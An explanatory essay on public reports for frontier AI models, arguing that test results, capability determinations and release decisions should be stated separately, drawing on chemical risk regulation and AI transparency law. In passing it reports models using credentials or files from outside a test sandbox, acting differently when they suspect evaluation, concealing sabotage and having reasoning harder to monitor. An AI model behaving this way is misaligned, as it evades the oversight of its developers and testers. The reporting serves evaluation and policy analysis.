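# Public reports on frontier AI models: keeping measured capability apart from release decisions

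## Results, determinations and decisions in a model release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer builds it. In November 2026 the term covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all released between the 9th and the 17th of the month, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Developers test such models before release, partly for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. At release they usually publish a report on the tests, the risks and the protections. This report is commonly called a system card, though some developers call it a model card or a model report.

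A system card contains three kinds of statement, often in the same paragraph and sometimes in the same sentence. A *result* is what a test measured, along with the test conditions and the uncertainty. A *determination* is the developer's conclusion about whether the model has reached a level of dangerous capability that the developer described beforehand. A *release decision* is the choice to deploy, restrict, delay or withhold the model, including any conditions attached. Regulators in older fields learned to state findings separately from decisions long before AI developers began reporting.

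### From a test to a release

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, an automated set of science questions runs quickly but often gives only partial insight, while studies that measure how much a model helps people take longer and give better evidence about harm outside the test.

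Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Because scores vary substantially with all of these, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises developers to disclose the limits of a score instead of presenting it as a complete measure of real-world risk. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will fail many dangerous-capability tests by declining to attempt them, so developers also test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

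Safeguards are measures that lower risk: refusal training, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, limits on access, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, and by December 2025 there were twelve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, identifies nine elements that recur in them. All twelve cover deployment safeguards, accountability and a procedure for updating the policy, and eleven cover security for the weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, nine specify when or how often to test, and eight set conditions for halting development.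 Only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full capability in testing. This gap is strange, because a low score is little evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the testers made little effort to draw it out.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, described in words, that calls for specified safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats. Most frameworks also describe their thresholds without setting a required score, although xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on benchmark numbers. Microsoft defends worded thresholds on the ground that they leave room for judgement while the understanding of risk is still developing. A test score alone can't establish that a model has reached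 such a threshold, so someone has to argue that the result fits the description.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual forms of that argument. The developer can compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged acceptable. It can test for a particular bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill that experts think keeps novices from making a weapon. Or it can simulate a long stretch of an attack and count how many more people succeed with the model than without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses comparison. It reports that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions). Comparison takes little work, but any error in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one. Opus 5 came out in July, and by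 September Anthropic rated alignment risk for its newest model "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

Companies also differ in how they move from a determination to a decision. Some frameworks attach a fixed set of safeguards to each threshold. Others call for a second assessment, before the deployment decision, of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

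### One score and what can follow from it

Suppose a developer tests its new model on 200 tasks, each requiring it to find and exploit a software flaw. The helpful-only version, with a tool for running code and one attempt per task, solves 124. The result is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 69% if the tasks are independent. Another team with the same model, tasks and tools should get about the same number.

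The developer's framework sets a capability threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately skilled attacker break into defended networks. The company said beforehand that it would treat 60% on this test as a sign that a model may have reached that threshold, which makes 60% an indicative threshold. The company's determination is its conclusion that the model has now reached the capability threshold. An outside expert could accept the 62% score but reject the determination, because the score's interval extends below 60% and nobody was defending the software in the test.

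The company then decides to offer the model only to security firms that pass a background check. This release decision draws on the determination and on how well the safeguards work, what rivals already sell, what customers will pay and how much risk the company will bear. The decision may be unwise or break a promise in the framework, but it cannot be factually wrong, as the 62% result could be.

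Developers whose models all score 62% can still make different determinations and release decisions. A second developer reasons that undefended software is too easy a target, so it determines that its model falls short of the threshold and releases it to everyone. A third determines that its model has reached the threshold but trusts its classifiers to block exploit-writing, so it also releases the model to everyone. A fourth makes the same determination as the third but does not trust its classifiers, so it keeps the model in-house.

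Different scores can also lead to the same decision. One company might restrict access to vetted firms after a score of 62%. Another might do so at 35% because its testers suspect that they elicited the model's capabilities poorly, so it treats the threshold as reached without having established that it was (a precautionary classification). A third might do so at 10% because it lacks the computing capacity to serve more customers. A reader of the press release could not tell which of these cases applied.

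Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and released Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations with looser safeguards. It made a single determination for both products, judging "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

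Developers can make similar release decisions for different reasons. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared two models that their developers at first kept from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 out of general caution, without knowing what the model could do. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 after tests in which, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Staged access has since become fairly common. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security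 customers.

With practice, a reader can sort a short news item into results, determinations and decisions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures are results. Anthropic's rating of the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low is a determination. Anthropic's decision was to split access again, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the safeguards as the reason Fable could go to all users. Both versions were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated, which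 Anthropic concedes makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. This weakens the inference from the 3.1% result to the low risk rating, but doesn't change the result itself.

### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the forerunner of these reports, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. The proposal responded to uneven performance across groups. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and the errors were discovered only once the systems were in use. A model card would therefore break down test scores by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and race. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats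 and recommendations.

None of the nine explains why the developer released the model. That made sense at the time, because the paper's worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. With a smile detector, it is more pressing to know whose smiles it misses than whether the public should have it.

Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) presented software for producing model cards from a standard template. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card guidance predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Developers wrote longer documents for these models but did not settle on a common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes information scattered across white papers, code repositories, model cards, system cards and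 blog posts, with ad hoc version tracking or none.

By 2026, system cards were as long as books. The Mythos Preview card ran to 244 pages, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), and the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*. Two days after publishing the June *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected several charts that were labeled Mythos instead of Fable. The error mattered because the two models have different safeguards.

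These reports are long, but the release decision has no consistent place in them. In April Anthropic wrote that it always includes a section on its release decision process, and the Mythos Preview card has one. The September card's table of contents lists no section by that name. The decision to offer the model in two forms appears in that card's executive summary and introduction.

### Who reads the reports

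Mitchell and colleagues already had a mixed readership in mind, from engineers and policymakers to people whom a model's errors might harm. For frontier models the needs of the main groups look roughly like this:

| Reader | From the result | From the determination | From the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Test conditions and uncertainty, in enough detail to compare developers | The threshold and the reasoning | Whether the developer kept to its framework and the law |
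| Other laboratories | Methods and elicitation, for comparison with their own models | Where a competitor draws the line | Which safeguards the competitor thought sufficient |
| Researchers | Detailed data and the known flaws of the test | An argument they can dispute | What evidence would have changed the choice |
| Customers | Performance of the version on sale | Whether their field counts as high-risk | Who gets access and what the safeguards block |
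| The public | A plain account of what the test involved | Whether the company thinks the model dangerous, and how sure it is | Who decided, and what risk remains |

Customers are perhaps the easiest to mislead by accident. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. That score is accurate, but it doesn't describe what a company buying Fable 5.2 will get. The two share an underlying model, but Help Net Security reported that when the classifiers block a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and that Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests.

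Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, doubt that one report can serve everybody. They argue that benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, who want to know where the real risks lie and who is accountable for them. Both have a stake in the matter, because the article promotes disclosure recommendations from Partnership on AI, which employs Wallace and uses Allison-Hope's consultancy as a supplier. Their point is still sound, and it is a reason to keep the layers separate within a report, so that a legislator can go straight to the determination and hand the scores behind it to someone qualified to check them. Some of the public does read model cards, or at least digests of them. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards that visitors can use to compare models and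 look for gaps in the reporting.

### What blurring does

When a report doesn't separate results, determinations and decisions, readers can mistake a business or policy choice for a finding. The invented company with a score of 10% and too few computers could truthfully announce that it was limiting access "following extensive safety testing", and readers would believe that the tests had revealed a danger.

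The abstract of the Mythos Preview card attributes the decision against general release to the model's large increase in capabilities. Many readers would infer that Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had required the restriction. A footnote on page 13 is enough to prevent that misreading: the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". On the next page, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. So Anthropic chose to restrict the model based on test findings, though its framework did not require this. Ars Technica reported the company's explanation with the qualifier "whatever the truth of this claim". Readers who share that suspicion can still check whether the model finds the flaws Anthropic reports before they consider the company's motive.

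A release decision can also affect how evidence is reported, because a company with a launch date has a reason to describe an awkward finding in words that fit the launch. In the abstract of its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported increases in some misaligned behaviours, including a greater capability for concealing sabotage, "though none rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". This describes the increases only by their effect on the decision, so readers cannot tell from it whether they were small or whether Anthropic would have deployed the model regardless. The wording is not evidence that Anthropic softened its findings, but it would make any softening hard to detect.

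Anthropic handled a similar case better in the September card. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic reported this result but classed it as inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and its targets were simulated people. Since the card presents the score and the judgement separately, readers can question the judgement, for example by asking whether simulated targets would also have made a low score inconclusive.

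The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and those who build it. That should help, although both groups still work for the company that wants to launch. A harder test is whether the developer can say in advance what score would change its decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reviewed the November card and complained that the numbers go up with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they have crossed a threshold. He thought most of the resulting decisions were good and agreed that the model had not reached the second biological threshold, but he still wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it.

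## The rule that findings should be stated apart from decisions

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) contains the best-known statement of this rule. During the 1970s the US Congress gave federal agencies wide powers over substances that might cause cancer. Scientists, companies and public-interest groups soon attacked the agencies' rulings on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and the way the agencies estimated risk. Some suspected that officials who wanted to restrict a substance distorted the science to support their decision. Congress asked for a study of whether to take the scientific work away from the regulators, and a committee of fourteen people from universities, industry, government and a trade union wrote the report in response.

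The committee divided regulatory work into two activities. Risk assessment means using facts to define the health effects of exposing people to a hazard. Risk management means weighing possible actions and choosing among them, which also involves engineering, cost and politics. An assessment has up to four steps, which carry over fairly well to frontier models, though the right-hand column here is only an analogy.

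| Step | For a chemical | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does the substance cause the health effect? | Can the model do the dangerous task at all? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the chance of the effect change with the dose? | How much more harm can someone do with more of the model's help? |
| Exposure assessment | Who meets the substance, how much and for how long, with and without controls? | Who gets access, and what do the safeguards let through? |
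| Risk characterization | How large is the risk, and how uncertain? | How large is the risk under each form of release, and how uncertain? |

Dangerous-capability tests mostly answer the question in the top row. If assessors find no hazard, they can stop there, because there is no need to estimate exposure for a model that can't do the task. Exposure is harder to estimate because it depends on who gets the model, so assessors must first know which forms of release are under consideration.

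### What the 1983 committee asked for

In Recommendation 1, in the fourth chapter, the National Research Council asks agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction between assessment of risks and the consideration of risk management alternatives". It separates "the scientific findings and policy judgments embodied in risk assessments" from the political, economic and technical considerations that shape what a regulator does. This does not fully separate science from policy, because assessment still includes some policy judgments. The committee conceded that no agency could remove all of them.

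Under Recommendation 2, an agency should publish a detailed written assessment before it decides whether to regulate a substance, and the assessment should separate the scientific basis of its conclusions from the policy basis. Together, the two recommendations separate what the evidence shows, what the assessors concluded from it partly on policy grounds, and what the managers did. These are close to the result, the determination and the release decision in a system card.

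The committee said the written assessment should describe the quality of the evidence, name the assumptions used to fill gaps in it, give a scientific reason for any departure from the agency's guidelines and state what remains unknown. The format should stay the same from one substance to the next so that readers become familiar with it. The committee thought that having to explain how it treated each step would make it harder for an agency to let its regulatory preferences influence the assessment unnoticed. Outside scientists with no stake in the substance should then review the assessment before any major decision, and the public should be able to read their evaluation.

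Important decisions *not* to regulate also need a written assessment, for example when an agency turns down a petition to act on a widely used chemical. This half of the recommendation may be the more relevant one for AI, because an ordinary launch is a decision not to restrict a model. A developer that found nothing alarming should therefore give readers the same account as one that found much to be alarmed about.

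### Judgement inside an assessment

The National Research Council listed the points at which someone assessing a possible carcinogen has to make a judgement, including 25 in hazard identification, 13 in dose-response assessment, and more in the other steps. For example, the assessor has to decide whether one positive animal study is enough or two are needed, whether benign tumours count the same as malignant ones, and which mathematical curve to use to extrapolate from the high doses given to laboratory rats to the low doses people encounter.

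Estimates of risk at low doses can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data. Regulators were often concerned with risks as low as 1 in 100,000, but the largest animal study on record, with 24,000 animals, could only measure the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Below that dose, assessors have to extrapolate from a curve, and several curves fit the same data reasonably well. For one carcinogen, a nitrosamine, the dose expected to cause cancer in one rat in a million was 0.03, 0.04 or 2.7 parts per billion, depending on the model. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest, and the committee doubted that any practicable experiment could show which curve was right.

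The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". People can make them without noticing. A toxicologist who bases an estimate on the most sensitive strain of rat may regard this as informed scientific judgement, while an official sees the same choice as a decision about how cautious to be.

A preference for or against regulation can affect these choices in two ways. An agency may be biased in the same direction for every chemical, or it may choose cautious assumptions for the chemicals it wants to restrict and relaxed ones for the rest. The committee proposed guidelines in which agencies would fix their choices in advance, with room for scientific exceptions. Guidelines make it much harder to vary the assumptions to suit each decision. They don't prevent a bias that is the same for every chemical, but they put it in writing, where critics can attack it.

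An indicative threshold works like one of these guidelines if the developer publishes it before testing, because the developer then can't easily dismiss the score as irrelevant after seeing it. But each AI company writes its own thresholds, whereas the committee wanted an independent board to draft one set of guidelines for the whole federal government.

### Distinction and separation

Writing findings and decisions separately is a conceptual distinction, while having different organisations employ the people responsible for each is an organisational separation, and either can exist without the other. One official could write a scrupulous assessment and later sign a ban. Two separate institutes could issue a joint statement in which nobody can tell the finding from the decision.

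An industry association and a bill in Congress had both proposed moving risk assessment to a body outside the agencies. The National Research Council shared their aim but rejected the move. Its committee compared programmes with different degrees of separation and found no clear evidence that separate staff kept management preferences out of the science. It also expected that isolated assessors would not know which policy options to model, that decision-makers would hear less about how uncertain the evidence was, and that assessments would arrive late. Reorganising staff would not solve the basic problem, which was a shortage of data. The committee's conclusion was more a judgement than a demonstration, since the agencies differed in so many ways that the committee itself thought it difficult to compare them.

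*Issues in Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 1993) summarises a workshop talk on ecological risk by D. Warner North, a decision analyst who had served on the committee behind the 1983 report. According to the summary, "it can be argued" that health risk assessment had gone too far in separating assessment from management, when the 1983 report had advocated only a distinction. This was one participant's hedged view and not a finding of the Council, though North was in a good position to know what the committee had meant. He also complained that agencies supported major regulatory decisions with simple procedures suited to screening. A developer makes much the same mistake if it rests an important determination on a quick automated question set because it already runs that set on every model.

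Two later Council reports brought managers and assessors closer together while still keeping findings separate from decisions. *Understanding Risk* (1996) said that the decision at hand should shape the analysis from the start and that the people affected should help frame the questions, rather than scientists writing a summary of the risk at the end and handing it over. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the four steps but added a planning phase before them, in which managers, assessors and other interested parties agree on the problem and on the options to compare. Managers would help set the question but would not influence the answer. The 2009 report also pointed out that agencies often assumed, without saying so, that chemicals nobody had properly studied carried no risk. Readers can easily make the same assumption about a capability that a system card doesn't mention.

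European rules for AI developers now include a mild organisational version of this rule. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must allocate four responsibilities among their people: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published by the European Commission's digital department, offers a detailed checklist for allocating them, and also covers the duty to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. A company could meet both requirements well and still publish a system card that doesn't separate its findings from its decisions.

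### Glyphosate in 2023

For food and pesticides the European Union did set up a separate institution. In 2002, after the crisis over mad cow disease, it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks. The Commission and the member states manage them, and EU food law lets them weigh other legitimate factors alongside EFSA's science. (The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, both assesses a medicine and decides on it.)

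The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire on 15 December 2023. Authorities in France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden drafted the assessment for its renewal, and EFSA announced its conclusions in July 2023 after a review with experts from the other member states. EFSA found no "critical areas of concern" for people, animals or the environment. It also found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, and gaps in the data on consumers' diets and on one of the chemical's impurities. It reached no firm conclusion on biodiversity, partly because managers, who are responsible for setting goals for what to protect, had not agreed on any.

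EFSA calls a concern critical when it affects every proposed use and so prevents approval, which makes the decision rule part of the definition. Someone who read "critical areas of concern" in the headline in its everyday sense would conclude that EFSA had found little wrong, when it had found a high risk to mammals in more than half of the uses.

The Commission proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for ten years. The proposal needed a qualified majority of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments voted in October and again in November, but neither vote produced a qualified majority for or against. France, Germany and the Netherlands abstained. The decision then fell to the Commission, which renewed the approval until December 2033 with conditions, including a ban on spraying crops to control the timing of the harvest. National governments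 still decide which glyphosate products to allow.

Separate institutions made it easy to see who had done what. France and the Netherlands had helped draft the assessment and then declined to back the renewal. These positions were consistent, because a government can accept a finding without wanting ten more years of spraying. But the Commission relied heavily on EFSA's conclusions when it defended its proposal, although no toxicology study can show that a renewal should last ten years. The separation also did not end the dispute. In 1983, the National Research Council had warned that even greatly improved assessments would leave people dissatisfied with the decisions.

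The scientists had also disagreed. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while EFSA judged it unlikely to be. The two bodies differed partly because the cancer agency relied on publicly available research and EFSA also used unpublished studies from manufacturers.

### Which error is worse

Disagreements like this one point to the most serious objection to the rule, which is that findings contain value judgements of their own, so no one can state them free of the concerns that drive decisions. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, a sensible person would demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient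 than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that a model has reached a capability threshold. Let *M* be the loss from missing this and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Declaring the model below the threshold has an expected loss of *pM*, and declaring it above has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. Declaring it below therefore has the lower expected loss only while *p* is less than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should declare the threshold reached once *p* passes 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Two developers who agree on all the evidence and put *p* at 30% could therefore make opposite determinations because they weigh the errors differently, and no evaluation of the model would show which was right.

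Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let decision-makers judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. This is good advice for determinations. A developer that wrote "we put the probability at 30%, and we treat anything above 10% as reached" would tell readers far more than most developers do now. But Rudner had already argued that stating a probability of 30% means accepting a claim about the evidence, and that this claim could also be wrong, with consequences.

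Heather Douglas extended the argument to the data in a 2000 paper on inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who is most afraid of missing a carcinogen has reason to call the doubtful slides cancerous, and one who is most afraid of needless regulation has reason not to. That choice affects the tumour counts and any probability calculated from them.

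The same thing can happen to an AI score. The invented model scored 62% on 200 hacking tasks, with a confidence interval that reached below the 60% indicative threshold. Suppose that in 10 of its 76 failures the model crashed the target program without taking control of it. A grader who counts those crashes as successes gets 134 out of 200, or 67%, without running another test. The interval becomes roughly 60.5% to 73.5%, which is entirely above the threshold.

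I don't think this defeats the rule, but the rule can't assume that findings are purely factual and that value judgments enter only at the decision.

The 1983 committee named these choices and listed many of them, so it never held that version. The best reply to Rudner and Douglas is that whoever makes such a choice should disclose it as a choice and, where this takes little work, show what result the alternative would have given. For example, a report that gives a score as "62%, or 67% if crashes count" lets readers with different concerns use the other number. The National Research Council wanted regulators to understand "the sensitivity of the results to the assumptions" for much the same reason. Ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 possible versions of a score, so someone still has to judge which of them are worth reporting.

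### A public list of choices

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers make choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that these choices are treated as technical. The Code of Practice requires some justifications, but in her view it lets developers decide how much to justify and what is relevant.

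She proposes that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, keep a public taxonomy of the steps at which value-laden choices are inevitable. The steps could range from identifying risks to monitoring models after release. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy, along with the principles behind it. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare companies, see where their positions cluster and ask outliers to explain themselves.

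Martino Lena gives three examples. OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, which she describes as a choice about which error to prefer. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but deployed the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to having embedded outside evaluators.

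Of these three choices, only the treatment of refusals involves inductive risk within a measurement. The deployment of Astra was a release decision based on a judgement about alignment, and the access given to the British institute concerns who checks the work. Classing all three as non-technical judgements would bring back some of the blurring between findings and decisions that the 1983 rule was meant to prevent. Developers could easily fix this by recording whether each choice affects a result, a determination or a release decision.

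The proposal answers part of the objection, because it accepts that values enter measurements and doesn't ask developers to remove them. The regulator would also own the list, so a company could not leave out a choice by regarding it as technical, as the toxicologist with the sensitive rats might. The list would do less about small choices, since the Office can ask how graders treat partial successes in general but can't sensibly ask about each crashed program. The developer, which gains from a launch, would also still decide which error is worse on behalf of the people who would suffer from it. Those people would have grounds to object once the choice was published, but they would have no power to change it.

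The 1983 committee went further and wanted guidelines to pick a default answer for the items on its list. Martino Lena deliberately does not propose this, because she thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards for such a fast-moving technology. She may be right about safety standards, but a default for scoring refusals or crashes is much narrower, and developers could depart from it if they gave a reason. Defaults would also make unusual choices easy to spot. Without them, the Office would have to compare dozens of explanations in each company's own words. The danger is that defaults become fixed in practice. In the talk that the National Research Council summarised in 1993, North complained that assessors rarely departed from theirs, even though the guidelines allowed it.

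## What the law requires developers to publish

Martino Lena's list of choices would add to publication duties already in law. In December 2026, the European Union's AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) were in force. New York and Illinois had enacted laws much like California's, with duties that begin in 2027 and 2028. The three state laws require large developers to publish a general account of how they make release decisions. None of the four laws plainly requires a developer to tell the public why it released a particular model. The EU Code requires signatories to give their reasons, but only to the regulator.

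### The European Union

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They must also keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The only document about the model that the Act itself requires them to publish is a summary of the training content, which does not include test results, determinations or reasons for release.

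The Code of Practice sets out in more detail how providers can comply with the Act. Providers can follow the Code or show compliance in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most of the large Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) provides for two main documents, a safety framework that covers all of a company's models and a Model Report on each model, which goes to the AI Office. The Model Report describes the model, the risk assessment and its results, and the safeguards. In it, the company must also justify in detail why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The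 company must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

This rule comes closer than any other in force to requiring a proper record of a release decision. The invented company whose model solved 62% of its hacking tasks would have to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable with vetted customers only, and what would change its decision, such as evidence that a vetted firm had leaked its access. Saying that it had restricted access after extensive testing would not be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz sought the same kind of information from Anthropic when he asked what higher number would have triggered the next biological threshold.

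He would have no right to read the answer, though. Signatories publish only summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A Model Report's summary has to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards, but it doesn't have to include the reasons for proceeding. A company can skip the summary if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

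The Code keeps findings and decisions fairly well separated inside the confidential report. METR's (2025) template framework, which companies can adapt, follows the Code in putting risk analysis and risk acceptance under separate headings. A signatory that organised its Model Report this way could publish the reasons for its decisions with little extra work, but the Code does not require it to.

### California

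SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

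Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. A smaller company's report need only include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A start-up with an extremely capable model could comply without publishing anything about the model's dangers.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes their approach to ten topics. These include how they define and assess capability thresholds, how they apply safeguards based on those assessments, and how they review both as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". For this last item, each developer writes one general account of its decision-making for all its models and reviews it at least yearly.

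For each new model, a large developer's transparency report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to fulfil its framework. The company may put all of this in a system card.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, reported in September, probably falls outside this definition,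 as do most of the findings about everyday misbehaviour that fill much of a system card.

"Results" is also a looser word here than it looks. The outcome of an assessment of catastrophic risk might be a score, a conclusion about a threshold, or both. Suppose the company with the 62% score published this:

> We assessed the model for cyber risk under our framework, with help from one outside firm, and found the risk acceptable with our safeguards in place.

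This arguably summarises an assessment, its result and the part outsiders played in it. It leaves out the score, the 60% indicative threshold and whether the company thinks its model has reached the capability threshold. A court might expect a summary to include more, but the statute doesn't define "summary".

The drafting history makes a stricter reading harder to defend. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds and to document the safeguards they adopted in response. The enacted text does not contain this explicit duty to publish a determination. Legal summaries can suggest that the law requires more than it does. The National Law Review describes the transparency report as covering the model's "capabilities, limitations, and the results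 of safety assessments", but the statute's list mentions neither capabilities nor limitations.

The summary of other steps comes closest of the four to describing a release decision. If a company's framework calls for a committee to review the safeguards before each launch, the company should report that the committee met. Readers would then know that the committee had reviewed the evidence, but not what persuaded its members.

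#### What stays with the state

Companies use their models internally before release, and sometimes without ever releasing them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law. An earlier draft may have required developers to publish this information. Stanford Law School's (2025) outline of the bill as it stood that August lists a provision headed "Internal use assessment publication".

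Reports of serious incidents also go to the Office and stay confidential. From January 2027, the Office must compile a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about these incidents.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. The invented company that kept its model in-house would therefore not have to publish one for that model. The National Research Council was concerned about unexplained decisions not to regulate. SB 53 raises the opposite concern, because a developer must always publish a document when it launches a model without restrictions but may leave no public record when it decides to withhold one.

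#### Promises the state can enforce

The law can make a large developer publish its reasons for a release in one indirect way. The developer must comply with its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not, so a company that promised in its framework to explain each release would be legally bound to do so. Anthropic said in April that it always includes a section on its release decision process, but that statement would be binding only if the company's framework contained it.

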